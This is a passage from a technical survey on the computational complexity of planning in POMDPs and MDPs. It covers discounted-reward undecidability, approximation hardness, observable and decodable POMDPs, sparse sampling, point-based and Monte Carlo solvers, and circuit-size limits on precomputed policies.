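The planning problems built from Post's puzzle need only a small change to show this. In those problems, the agent has no observations, and a plan succeeds with probability above 1/7 if and only if it solves the puzzle. Suppose the agent now earns 6/7 if it stops in an accepting state, −1/7 if it stops anywhere else, and nothing at any other time. A plan that stops after $m$ actions and succeeds with probability $p$ has the value

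$$\gamma^m\left[\tfrac67\,p-\tfrac17\,(1-p)\right]=\gamma^m\left(p-\tfrac17\right).$$

Discounting makes this number smaller but doesn't change its sign. An agent that never stops earns 0. The best value is therefore above 0 if the puzzle has a solution and equal to 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm for the strict threshold problem would decide whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution.

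The original proof by Madani and colleagues instead relies mainly on what *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a "leaky" automaton, which has a fixed probability of ending its run at each step. Discounting is equivalent to this kind of constant risk. Balle, Gourdeau and Panangaden (2018), in *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata*, point out that the rewards in this proof are never negative and depend only on the state.

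In the puzzle example, the non-strict question is whether the best value is at least 0. The answer is always yes, because the agent can choose never to stop. The example therefore doesn't show whether the non-strict problem is decidable, which Latha and colleagues still listed as an open question in October 2026.

### What a planner can confirm

A planner can compare $V^*$ with a threshold $c$ by computing $V_N$ for larger and larger $N$. It can stop once $V_N-\varepsilon_N>c$, which shows that $V^*>c$, or once $V_N+\varepsilon_N<c$, which shows that $V^*<c$. One of these must eventually happen unless $V^*=c$.

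| Best value | Does it exceed $c$? | Is it at least $c$? | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $c$ | Yes | Yes | Confirms this in finite time |
| Equal to $c$ | No | Yes | Runs forever |
| Below $c$ | No | No | Confirms this in finite time |

A problem is recursively enumerable if some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". The strict discounted problem has this property. For the non-strict problem, a program can eventually confirm every "no" answer.

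The strict problem for undiscounted total reward is also recursively enumerable, because a search through finite plans eventually confirms every "yes" answer. But without discounting, the planner has no upper bound that converges to the best value. Discounting provides one, which leaves exact ties as the only obstacle to deciding the problem.

This also explains why the non-strict problem has been hard to settle. One way to prove it undecidable would be to turn each program into a planning problem whose best value equals the threshold if the program runs forever and falls below it if the program halts. In the puzzle construction, a halting program instead gives the agent a good plan and so raises the best value. Proving the problem decidable would require a method for recognizing ties.

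Deciding whether a discounted sum can exactly equal a target is difficult even without chance or hidden states. Suppose each reward in an infinite sequence is either 0 or 1, the discount factor is 2/5, and the target is 1.2. Checking the rewards in order shows that the first 13 are forced and neither value is possible for the fourteenth, so the sum can't be 1.2. For another target, the calculation might go on forever without repeating. The general question is the target discounted sum problem, which *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (2016) describes as long open. That report shows that if the agent in a POMDP can't observe its rewards, guaranteeing a minimum discounted reward involves a calculation at least as hard as this problem.

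### Expected value and risk

Latha and colleagues compare four ways of adding up rewards and four ways of evaluating an uncertain total. Besides expected value, they consider:

- mean-variance, the expected total minus a multiple $\lambda$ of its variance
- conditional value-at-risk, the average total over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs
- entropic risk, $\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ for a total $X$, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes when $\theta$ is negative.

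| Measure | Finite horizon | Total reward | Average reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Strict undecidable, non-strict open |
| Mean-variance | Decidable, PSPACE-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable | Both open |
| Conditional value-at-risk | Decidable, PSPACE-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable | Strict undecidable, non-strict open |
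| Entropic risk | Decidable, PSPACE-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable | Both open |

A planner can approximate every discounted value in the last column to any precision. Ignoring rewards after step $N$ changes the discounted total of each run by at most $\varepsilon_N$, so it also changes three of the four measures by at most $\varepsilon_N$. For mean-variance, the bound is larger by a factor of $1+4\lambda R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 that subtracts a tenth of the variance would have to look 192 steps ahead instead of 149 to guarantee the same precision.

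The proof for conditional value-at-risk depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 when it first reaches a goal and nothing otherwise, and its objective is the average discounted reward over the worst tenth of runs. Discounting shrinks the reward for a late success but never to zero, so this average is above zero if and only if more than 90% of all runs reach the goal. Deciding whether the average can exceed zero is therefore equivalent to the undiscounted problem of deciding whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 90%, which is undecidable.

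With entropic risk over a finite horizon, a planner can rule out ties. The comparison with the threshold involves powers of $e$, so the planner can't do it in exact fractions. Instead, it can treat the relevant root of $e$ as an unknown and find the finitely many values at which the answer would change. These values are all algebraic, meaning they are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. No root of $e$ is algebraic, so it can't equal any of these values, and the planner only has to calculate enough of its digits to see whether it lies above or below each one.

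### Conflicting statements about approximation

Published papers contradict each other on whether discounted problems can be approximated. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Madani and colleagues listed discounted reward among the undecidable cases and added that the results also apply to the corresponding approximation problems. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) wrote in their survey, *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, that finding even near-optimal solutions for discounted POMDPs is undecidable. Steve Hanks co-wrote both papers. In the abstract of the 2003 journal version, Madani and colleagues limited the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

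The 2003 wording is correct. Truncation refutes the broader claim if "near-optimal" means a value within a fixed amount of the best. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that value iteration can approximate discounted values to any precision, and that the difficulty is scale. Bovy and colleagues call the discounted problem undecidable, but this is true only of exact thresholds.

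If rewards can be negative, it is still impossible to always estimate the best value to within a factor of two. In the puzzle example, an algorithm that did this would have to output 0 when the value is 0 and a positive number when it is positive, so it would solve the puzzle. This matters little to an agent whose utilities have a fixed scale, because the values it can't tell apart from zero are tiny.

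### What an acting agent loses

An agent can choose a nearly optimal action without determining whether its best value exceeds a threshold. It can estimate the value of each available action by truncation and take the one with the highest estimate.

The small losses can add up if the agent repeats this calculation at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, each choice loses at most $\varepsilon_N$, so the discounted total loss is at most $\varepsilon_N/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, looking 207 steps ahead each time keeps the total loss below 0.01, compared with 149 steps if the agent makes one plan and sticks to it.

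Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove a similar result for environments that follow any computable probabilistic rule, even one that depends on the whole history. If the agent knows the rule and its discounting is computable, it can compute a nearly optimal policy. In general, they show only that an exactly optimal policy is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can be sure when it has settled. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), attributes the difference to ties between actions, which an exactly optimal policy has to identify in order to break but a nearly optimal policy can ignore.

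An example with two gates shows that no algorithm can always choose an exactly optimal action. Behind each gate is a planning problem built from Post's puzzle, with a best value of 0 if the puzzle has no solution and slightly more if it has one. For any computer program, we can design the left puzzle to have a solution if and only if the program halts with the output "left", and the right puzzle to have one if and only if it halts with the output "right". If the program does neither, the gates are tied and either choice is optimal.

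Suppose an algorithm could always name an optimal gate. Someone could then write a program that runs the algorithm on the two gates built from the program's own code and outputs the name of the gate the algorithm did not choose. If the algorithm names the left gate, the program outputs "right", so the right gate is better and the algorithm is wrong. If the algorithm names the right gate, the program outputs "left", so the left gate is better and the algorithm is again wrong.

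The agent loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong gate, because a solvable puzzle adds less than one ten-millionth to its expected reward. But no general method can prove which gate is better. If the gates were tied, an agent that required such a proof before acting would wait forever. Setting a tolerance in advance would let it act after a finite calculation.

### Goals that can be decided without discounting

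Discounting doesn't suit every goal. Someone who wants a robot to reach its dock eventually, or never to enter a dangerous area, may not want to treat distant failures as unimportant. Algorithms still exist for some of these goals and for some classes of POMDP.

Avoiding bad states forever is easier than reaching a good one. Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe in any POMDP, but no algorithm can do this for reaching a target. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the strict threshold problem for safety is undecidable but recursively enumerable. A run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which the agent can guarantee its safety using a policy with finite memory. A planner can therefore check the finite-memory policies one by one, each in polynomial time.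 In one example, a robot whose moves succeed 90% of the time has to make three moves past dangerous cells. A policy with four memory states gets through with probability 0.729 and then moves back and forth between two safe cells.

For reaching a target, it helps if the POMDP sometimes reveals its state. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies POMDPs in which, at every step, the agent has a positive probability of learning the true state. It also considers parity goals, which give each state a whole number and require the smallest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. Such goals can express requirements like "return to the dock again and again" or "eventually leave the danger zone for good".

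| Question | Goal | General POMDPs | Revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | Reach a target | EXP-complete | In EXP |
| | Parity | Undecidable | EXP-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Reach a target | Undecidable | In EXP |
| | Parity | Undecidable | EXP-complete |
| What is its best probability, approximately? | Reach a target | No algorithm | Exponential time |
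| | Parity | No algorithm | Exponential time |

The first two questions can have different answers in a general POMDP. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem wants only to find the prize, gets one attempt and can listen as often as it likes without penalty. If it waits until one side leads by two growls, it finds the prize with probability 0.970, and a lead of four raises this to 0.999. Waiting for a larger lead can bring the probability as close to 1 as the agent likes, but no policy succeeds with probability exactly 1. In revealing POMDPs, the two answers always agree, and an optimal policy exists.

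*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) attributes the undecidability results to losses of information that accumulate over unlimited time. Each revelation stops the accumulation by returning the agent to one of finitely many beliefs.

Asadi and colleagues turn this into a bound on the horizon. They show that under some optimal policy, the agent has at least a fixed probability $q$ in every block of $n$ steps of learning that it has reached the target or that the target is out of reach. The probability that it still doesn't know after $k$ blocks is at most $(1-q)^k$. This bound shrinks geometrically, like $\gamma^N$, so a planner can again stop at a finite horizon. If $q=0.1$ and $n=5$, for example, 220 steps are enough to reduce the probability to below 1%.

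Belly and colleagues also study POMDPs in which revelations are certain to keep occurring but may be far apart, such as a system that occasionally resets and signals when it does. In one family of examples, a POMDP with 12 states needs at least 1,023 steps before a revelation is possible. In the cases they can decide, the planner only has to track which states are possible, not their probabilities, so a POMDP with $n$ states reduces to a finite MDP with at most $2^n-1$ states. This reduction can fail without revelations. If an agent is almost certain to slip into a bad state eventually but gets no signal when it does, the good state always remains possible, and tracking only the possible states doesn't capture that its probability is shrinking to zero.

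Approximation is possible even for some POMDPs that don't reveal their state. Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible then never grows, so once it knows the state, it always will. The class includes the tiger problem, if the game ends when a door opens, and any MDP whose rules the agent is unsure of, if it has a prior over finitely many alternatives.

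For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any precision. If the agent keeps acting within a fixed collection of sets of possible states, its observations may distinguish between some of the states, and it can then become as confident as it likes about which group it is in. Otherwise, it learns nothing more from them and can hold only finitely many beliefs. The algorithm uses this to calculate upper and lower bounds that converge on the best probability.

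These classes remove the undecidability but not necessarily the cost: revealing POMDPs are still PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon.

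## Settling for a nearly optimal plan

Discounted problems with an infinite horizon become computable if we accept a small loss. Problems with a finite horizon are already computable, so accepting a loss would be useful only if it made planning fast. It doesn't in the worst case, because no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the best achievable reward even to within a factor of 100 unless P = PSPACE. Planning becomes easier if each observation carries enough information about the hidden state.

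### How a small gap becomes a large one

Lusena and colleagues consider multiplicative guarantees, where a plan's value is at least a fixed fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $V^*$, and additive guarantees, where it is within a fixed amount $k$ of $V^*$. They assume that the input lists every state and that rewards are never negative but can be arbitrarily large.

Under these assumptions, a planner with any additive guarantee could also achieve an arbitrarily small relative error. For example, a planner that always came within 1 of the optimum could multiply every reward by a million, solve the new problem and divide the answer by a million. Its error would be at most one-millionth, and each reward would be only about 20 binary digits longer. This trick doesn't work if utilities have a fixed scale, but the problem remains hard. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning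 in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, report that achieving a constant additive error is PSPACE-hard even with rewards between 0 and 1.

The simplest hardness proof starts from the blind MDP that encodes a formula with $m$ clauses and hides one of them from the agent. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$. Lusena and colleagues chain together $m^2$ copies of this problem, each with a newly drawn clause, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent passes them all. The best value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise it is at most

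$$\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{m^2}\le e^{-m}.$$

For a formula with ten clauses, the best plan for a single copy has value 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.9 if it is not. With a hundred copies, the bound for an unsatisfiable formula drops to about 0.00003. A polynomial-time planner that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum could therefore distinguish the two cases, which would imply P = NP.

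Repetition alone isn't enough for quantified formulas, because a false formula with $u$ "for all" variables may lower the chance of success by only $1/(m2^u)$, so the chain would need exponentially many copies. Lusena and colleagues instead start from Adi Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE. The proof turns any problem in PSPACE into a game against coin flips that the agent either can win with probability above $1-2^{-c}$ or cannot win with probability above $2^{-c}$, for any chosen constant $c$.

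To preserve this gap, the environment has to check the whole formula instead of one hidden clause. Its state is too small to record every variable, so the agent must give a variable's value again each time a clause mentions it. The agent could change its answers, so the environment secretly stores the value of one variable chosen at random. If the agent contradicts that value, it goes to a "penalty box" and receives no reward in any later round.

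In a single round, the agent may gain by cheating, because it can easily lie about a variable that the environment didn't store. But over $k$ rounds with $n$ variables, cheating can add at most $2n$ to the expected total. The best expected total is above $k(1-2^{-c})$ if the game is winnable and at most $k2^{-c}+2n$ if it isn't. With 100 variables, $c=7$ and 10,000 rounds, it is either above 9,900 or below 280. Increasing $k$ and $c$ can make the ratio between the two cases as large as desired.

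Looking only for simple policies doesn't help either. Lusena and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy that is at least as good as the average memoryless policy. In the POMDPs they construct, a policy earns a reward only if it encodes a satisfying assignment to a Boolean formula, so when the formula is satisfiable, only an optimal policy does at least as well as the average.

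### Observations that separate beliefs

In the chained blind MDPs, the agent never learns anything about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues study POMDPs in which every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let $Ob$ be the distribution of the next observation when the state has distribution $b$, and measure the distance between two distributions by summing the absolute differences of their probabilities. A POMDP is $\kappa$-observable if, for every two distributions $b$ and $b'$,

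$$\|Ob-Ob'\|_1\ge\kappa\,\|b-b'\|_1.$$

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem heard an 85% accurate growl after every action. Then $\kappa$ would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The condition doesn't restrict how actions change the state. This is useful in practice because an engineer may be able to install better sensors but not change what the actions do.

Observability makes old information unimportant. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs, $b$ and $b'$, and then see the same observation. If $b$ is correct, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, changes on average according to

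$$\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\mathrm{KL}(b_o\,\|\,b'_o)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')-\mathrm{KL}(Ob\,\|\,Ob'),$$

where $b_o$ and $b'_o$ are the beliefs after observation $o$. Observability keeps the last term from being too small. Golowich and colleagues use a finer version of this argument to show that the expected distance between the beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

A planner can therefore remember only the last $L$ actions and observations and assume that all states were equally likely before then. It uses backward induction over all possible windows of this length. Because $L$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, the running time is at most

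$$H\,(|\Omega||A|)^{C\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\kappa^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows like a power of a logarithm. For an input of size 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

The theorem describes how planning time grows, but the constants in its proofs are too large to give a practical window length. If one observer knows that the tiger is on the left and another starts at 50–50, the average distance between their beliefs falls below 0.01 after 11 growls. The simpler of the two proofs by Golowich and colleagues guarantees this only after about 1.2 million steps, and the constant in the other proof is far larger.

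Near-optimal planning can be intractable even when every two states produce clearly different distributions of observations. Golowich and colleagues represent each clause of a formula by two twin states. One twin produces a random symbol from half of the alphabet, and the other produces one from the other half. Different clauses divide the alphabet differently, so any two states can be told apart by their distributions of symbols. But if the environment picks a twin at random at every step, the symbol is uniformly random whatever the clause, and the agent learns nothing about the clause. A planner that ran in time polynomial in the problem's size and in $1/\varepsilon$ could then solve satisfiability. Observability rules out this construction because it requires different mixtures of states, as well as different single states, to produce clearly different distributions of observations.

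### A decoder that is sometimes right

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A decoder is a rule, possibly randomized, that guesses the state from the current observation alone. A POMDP is $\rho$-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least $\rho$ whatever the true state is:

$$\sum_o O(s,o)\,D(s\mid o)\ge\rho\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

Here $O(s,o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$, and $D(s\mid o)$ is the probability that the decoder then guesses $s$. If every action is followed by a growl that is 85% accurate, guessing the side it comes from gives $\rho=0.85$. If each observation can come from at most $m$ states, guessing among them at random gives $\rho\ge1/m$. This bound holds even if some states are indistinguishable, which makes $\kappa=0$.

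Every $\kappa$-observable POMDP is at least $\kappa^2/9$-decodable. Decodability is also easier to check: a linear program finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues prove that a planner can find an ε-optimal policy in time

$$\mathrm{poly}(\text{input size})\left(\frac{C_1|A||\Omega||S|H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

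where $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants and each reward is between 0 and 1. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the best decoder and attach its guess to every observation.
2. Imagine a hidden coin at each step that lands heads with probability $\rho/2$. Heads means that the guess is certainly correct, which counts as a reveal. The decoder is accurate enough to allow this description, although the agent never sees the coin.
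3. Remember the last $L=\lceil(2/\rho)\ln(4H^2/\varepsilon)\rceil$ steps, or all $H$ if that is fewer. A longer run without a reveal is so unlikely that ignoring the possibility costs at most $\varepsilon/4$.
4. For each possible time of the latest reveal, start from the state guessed at that time and apply Bayes' rule to the actions and observations since then. This gives one belief for each possible time.
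5. Keep a probability for each of these times. The agent's overall belief is the average of the separate beliefs, weighted by these probabilities.
6. Round the probabilities to a grid with accuracy $\varepsilon/(8H^2)$. The rounding errors cost at most another $\varepsilon/4$ over the whole run.
7. Use backward induction over every combination of time, recent steps and rounded probabilities.

Early in a run, there may not have been a reveal yet, so the planner must also consider starting from the known initial distribution. Older history still affects the belief, but only through the probabilities in step 5, so the proof doesn't require the effect of the starting belief to fade. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower condition, and Dobson and colleagues extended it to decodable POMDPs.

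The formula gives $L=25$ for 100 steps of the tiger problem with a growl after every action, rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a permitted loss of 1. Each remembered step has 12 combinations of action, observation and guess, so there are about $10^{27}$ possible windows, not counting the rounded probabilities. Like the theorem for observable POMDPs, this result mainly describes how computation grows with problem size. It is also of little use when observations are poor. In a blind MDP with 1,000 states, $\rho$ is only 1/1,000, so the exponent is 1,000 times larger than with perfect observations.

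### The lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also proved that quasipolynomial time is nearly the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. They turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a POMDP with many trials. Each trial has a hidden random clause, and the agent assigns values to the variables. At every step, the sensor reveals the whole state with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise produces random noise.

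Suppose $n=200$ and $\kappa=1/2$. Each action sets ten variables at once, so a trial lasts 20 steps, and the sensor reveals nothing in about one trial in a million. In such a trial, the agent has no information to guide its actions, so it fails with probability at least $1/m$ if the formula is unsatisfiable. The POMDP repeats the trials often enough that the best overall chance of success is at most 1/2 for an unsatisfiable formula, compared with 1 for a satisfiable one.

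If $\kappa$ stays fixed, the size $K$ of this POMDP grows exponentially with $\sqrt n$, so $\log K$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$ and $K^{\log K}$ is exponential in $n$. A planner whose exponent grew more slowly than $\log K$ would solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, contradicting the hypothesis. These POMDPs also have a constant $\rho$, so Dobson and colleagues obtain the same limit for decodable problems.

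Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has since refuted the hypothesis, so this argument no longer rules out a faster planner. The construction still shows that a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$. A $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm can be much slower than that, so the refutation alone does not make such a planner likely.

### Sampling possible futures

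Sparse sampling makes planning time independent of the number of states. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published the method in 2002 for MDPs with a simulator, a program that returns a random next state for any state and action. Starting from the current state, the planner simulates each action $C$ times. It repeats this from every sampled state until it reaches the chosen depth. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the estimate for an action with $t$ steps to go as

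$$\hat Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{a'}\hat Q_{t-1}(s'_i,a'),$$

where $\hat Q_0=0$ and $s'_1,\dots,s'_C$ are the sampled next states. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, observes the new state and runs the procedure again.

*Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) explains that the number of samples required for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) gives the total number of simulator calls as on the order of $(|A|C)^H$. The table compares this with backward induction for three actions and ten samples per action.

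| States | Steps ahead | Operations for backward induction | Simulator calls for sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 15 million | 24 million |
| 1,000 | 20 | 60 million | $3.5\times10^{29}$ |
| 1 billion | 5 | $1.5\times10^{19}$ | 24 million |
| 1 billion | 20 | $6\times10^{19}$ | $3.5\times10^{29}$ |

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.16. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples. With that many samples at every node, looking five steps ahead takes about $2.4\times10^{19}$ calls.

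A planner that has only a black-box simulator cannot avoid the exponential dependence on the horizon in the worst case, as Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) note in *Graph Sparse Sampling*. There might be a single reward that can be reached only by one exact sequence of actions, and the planner might have to try nearly every sequence to find it.

Sparse sampling also works for POMDPs if the planner samples beliefs or histories instead of states. An exact search through all histories has $|A||\Omega|$ branches at each step, while sampling $C$ observations for each action gives $|A|C$. This helps a robot whose camera can return millions of different images, but it doesn't remove the curse of history.

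For MDPs with continuous states, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman avoid the branching by using the same sampled next states for every action and weighting each sample by how likely the action was to produce it. With 1,000 samples per step and three actions per sample, each step requires about three million comparisons, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The accuracy guarantee requires different actions to lead to overlapping sets of states, because otherwise most of the shared samples are of little use for evaluating any one action. On long-horizon control tasks, their method substantially outperformed planners that build trees.

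### Solvers for large POMDPs

Point-based solvers, such as Perseus and SARSOP, modify exact value iteration by choosing a limited set of beliefs and keeping only the best vector at each one, so 500 beliefs never need more than 500 vectors. In ten steps of the tiger problem, an agent starting at 50–50 can reach 19 beliefs, and these are enough to find the exact optimum. In larger problems, the method depends on the chosen beliefs being close to those the agent will actually encounter. Golowich and colleagues show that even in observable POMDPs, a set that comes close to every reachable belief may have to be exponentially large.

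Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations from the current situation and concentrates on the actions that have done best so far. POMCP applies this to POMDPs by representing the belief as a collection of sampled states. When David Silver and Joel Veness introduced it in 2010, they tested it on a version of Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states and a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$. A related planner, DESPOT, draws a limited number of random scenarios in advance and builds its tree only from observations that occur in them.

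Concentrating on promising actions saves time, but the best action may do badly in the first few simulations, and the search may then take a very long time to return to it. According to *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022), the worst-case number of simulations is a tower of exponentials, far worse than for sparse sampling. The paper describes a compromise, forward search sparse sampling, which performs about as well as Monte Carlo tree search in practice but keeps sparse sampling's guarantees.

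The loss from using these solvers is hard to measure on large problems because nobody can compute the optimum for comparison. SARSOP computes both a policy and an upper bound on the best value, so the policy's loss on that problem is at most the gap between the bound and the policy's value. The gap is not guaranteed to be small after a reasonable running time.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a different kind of check. Their program generalizes from actions chosen by DESPOT to a policy with finite memory, then uses a model checker to calculate that policy's exact probability of staying safe. If the probability is lower than required, the program uses the failures to revise the policy. Passing the check proves that the policy is safe enough, but not that it is close to optimal.

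## Limits on policies computed in advance

Planners such as POMCP search again before every action. An agent could instead do the hard computation once in advance, store the result, and look up each action when needed. Such an amortized policy requires little computation per decision. Training a neural network is the most familiar way to produce one.

Computing a policy in advance works well for small problems such as the tiger problem, where the agent only has to count growls, but it probably doesn't work in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that an agent limited to polynomial time and memory while acting most likely can't follow an optimal policy for POMDPs in general, even after unlimited precomputation. Without the limit on memory, the agent could store a table of the best action for every history. For 20 steps of the tiger problem,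 that table would have about 730 trillion entries.

### Stored results as advice

"Most likely" stands for an assumption about the complexity class P/poly, which contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with an advice string. An advice string is extra information that the program receives along with its input. It may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, and its size must be polynomial in that length.

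There is no limit on how hard the advice can be to compute. A single bit for each input length $n$ could record whether the $n$th computer program halts, so P/poly contains some undecidable problems. But a string of polynomial length is too short to list the answer for every input, because there are about $10^{30}$ inputs of 100 bits.

P/poly also has a definition in terms of circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of input bits. A problem is in P/poly if and only if it has a circuit of polynomial size for each input length.

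The precomputation theorem holds if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. We can prove this by changing the POMDP that encodes a quantified formula so that a single POMDP covers every formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

1. The environment secretly picks a number from 1 to $m$. It then shows the agent $m$ random clauses of three terms each, and remembers the clause whose number it picked.
2. The agent chooses whether to play. Declining carries a penalty of $1/(m2^{u+1})$, where $u$ is the number of "for all" variables.
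3. If the agent plays, the run continues as in the original POMDP, with "exists" and "for all" variables alternating and a penalty of 1 if the remembered clause ends up false.

The POMDP stays small because its state needs to hold at most two clauses, the one displayed and the one remembered, and only $8n^3$ clauses are possible.

If the formula is true, the agent can play without any penalty, so playing is better than declining. If it is false, playing carries an expected penalty of at least $1/(m2^u)$, which is twice the penalty for declining. Every formula has a positive chance of appearing, so an optimal policy must play exactly when the formula is true, and we can therefore use its choice to determine whether any given formula is true.

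If this POMDP had an efficient on-line implementation for every $n$ and $m$, its stored data would serve as an advice string. A program could test a formula by presenting its clauses to the stored policy and checking whether the policy plays. This would solve QSAT in polynomial time with advice, and since every problem in PSPACE reduces to QSAT, all of PSPACE would be in P/poly.

The theorem also explains why exact solvers produce long lists of vectors. An agent with a short list for each step could act quickly by updating its belief with Bayes' rule and choosing the vector with the highest value at that belief. So unless PSPACE is contained in P/poly, some POMDPs need lists longer than any polynomial, however well the solver prunes them.

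### If PSPACE had small circuits

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if PSPACE were contained in P/poly, two blocks of quantifiers would be enough to express any problem in PSPACE. A QSAT formula may alternate between "exists" and "for all" hundreds of times, but if small circuits could solve QSAT, the formula would be equivalent to the statement "there exists a circuit that passes all the checks and answers yes for this formula".

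The checks compare the circuit's answers with one another. If a formula begins with $\exists x$, the circuit should answer yes exactly when it answers yes for at least one of the two formulas obtained by fixing $x$, and if it begins with $\forall x$, exactly when it answers yes for both. Once every variable has a value, the circuit's answer can be checked by evaluating the formula directly. A circuit that passes every check is correct for every formula of the relevant size.

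Most theorists doubt that such a collapse is possible, but nobody has ruled it out. Ruling it out would prove P ≠ PSPACE, because P is contained in P/poly. To illustrate why such proofs are difficult, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as finding large groups of mutual friends. Anthropic's proof of the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP gives a lower bound of this general kind. According to Computational Complexity, it shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, more than any polynomial, to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant.

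### Good policies with no short description

In the POMDP above, only exact optimality is hard, since an agent that always declines loses very little. A stronger result from 2002 covers policies that are far from optimal, in MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, studies MDPs with compact descriptions, whose states consist of $n$ on-off variables.

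The argument uses the same theorem, IP = PSPACE, that Lusena and colleagues used for approximate planning. In its version of the game, a prover answers random questions from a verifier with limited computing power. If the answer to the PSPACE problem is "yes", the prover has a strategy that always convinces the verifier. If the answer is "no", no strategy convinces the verifier with probability greater than $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the input.

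In Allender and colleagues' construction, the agent is the prover and the state is the verifier's complete configuration. Each action either sends the verifier one bit or lets it carry out its next step. Each bit of the next configuration depends on only a few bits of the current one, so the MDP has a short description despite having exponentially many states. The agent's total reward is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise.

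If PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, then for any polynomials $s$ and $a$, and for infinitely many $n$, no circuit of size $s(n)$ computes a policy whose expected reward is more than $1/a(n)$ of the optimum. For example, $a(n)$ could be $n^{10}$.

To see why, suppose that small circuits could always achieve that fraction. A program could use the circuit as the prover, play the game $a(n)$ times, and answer "yes" if the verifier ever accepted. When the right answer is "yes", every game would fail with probability at most

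$$\left(1-\frac1{a(n)}\right)^{a(n)}\le\frac1e\approx0.37.$$

When the right answer is "no", the probability of a false "yes" would be at most $a(n)/2^n$. With 100 games and a 50-bit input, this is about one in 11 trillion. Repeating the whole test makes both errors negligible, and suitable coin flips can be built into a circuit. The original problem would then have small circuits, which contradicts the assumption.

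In these MDPs, no good policy has a short description. NP-complete problems are usually hard for a different reason. A way of colouring a map with three colours, for example, may be hard to find, but it has a short description. Allender and colleagues also note that the MDPs can be chosen so that any small circuit does badly from a non-negligible fraction of states.

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar gap for circuits of fixed depth. In a broad class of MDPs, small circuits of this kind can represent the transition and reward functions, but the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state, needs exponentially large ones. Storing a model of an environment can therefore take much less space than storing the values an agent needs to act well in it.

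### Why training can't remove the limit

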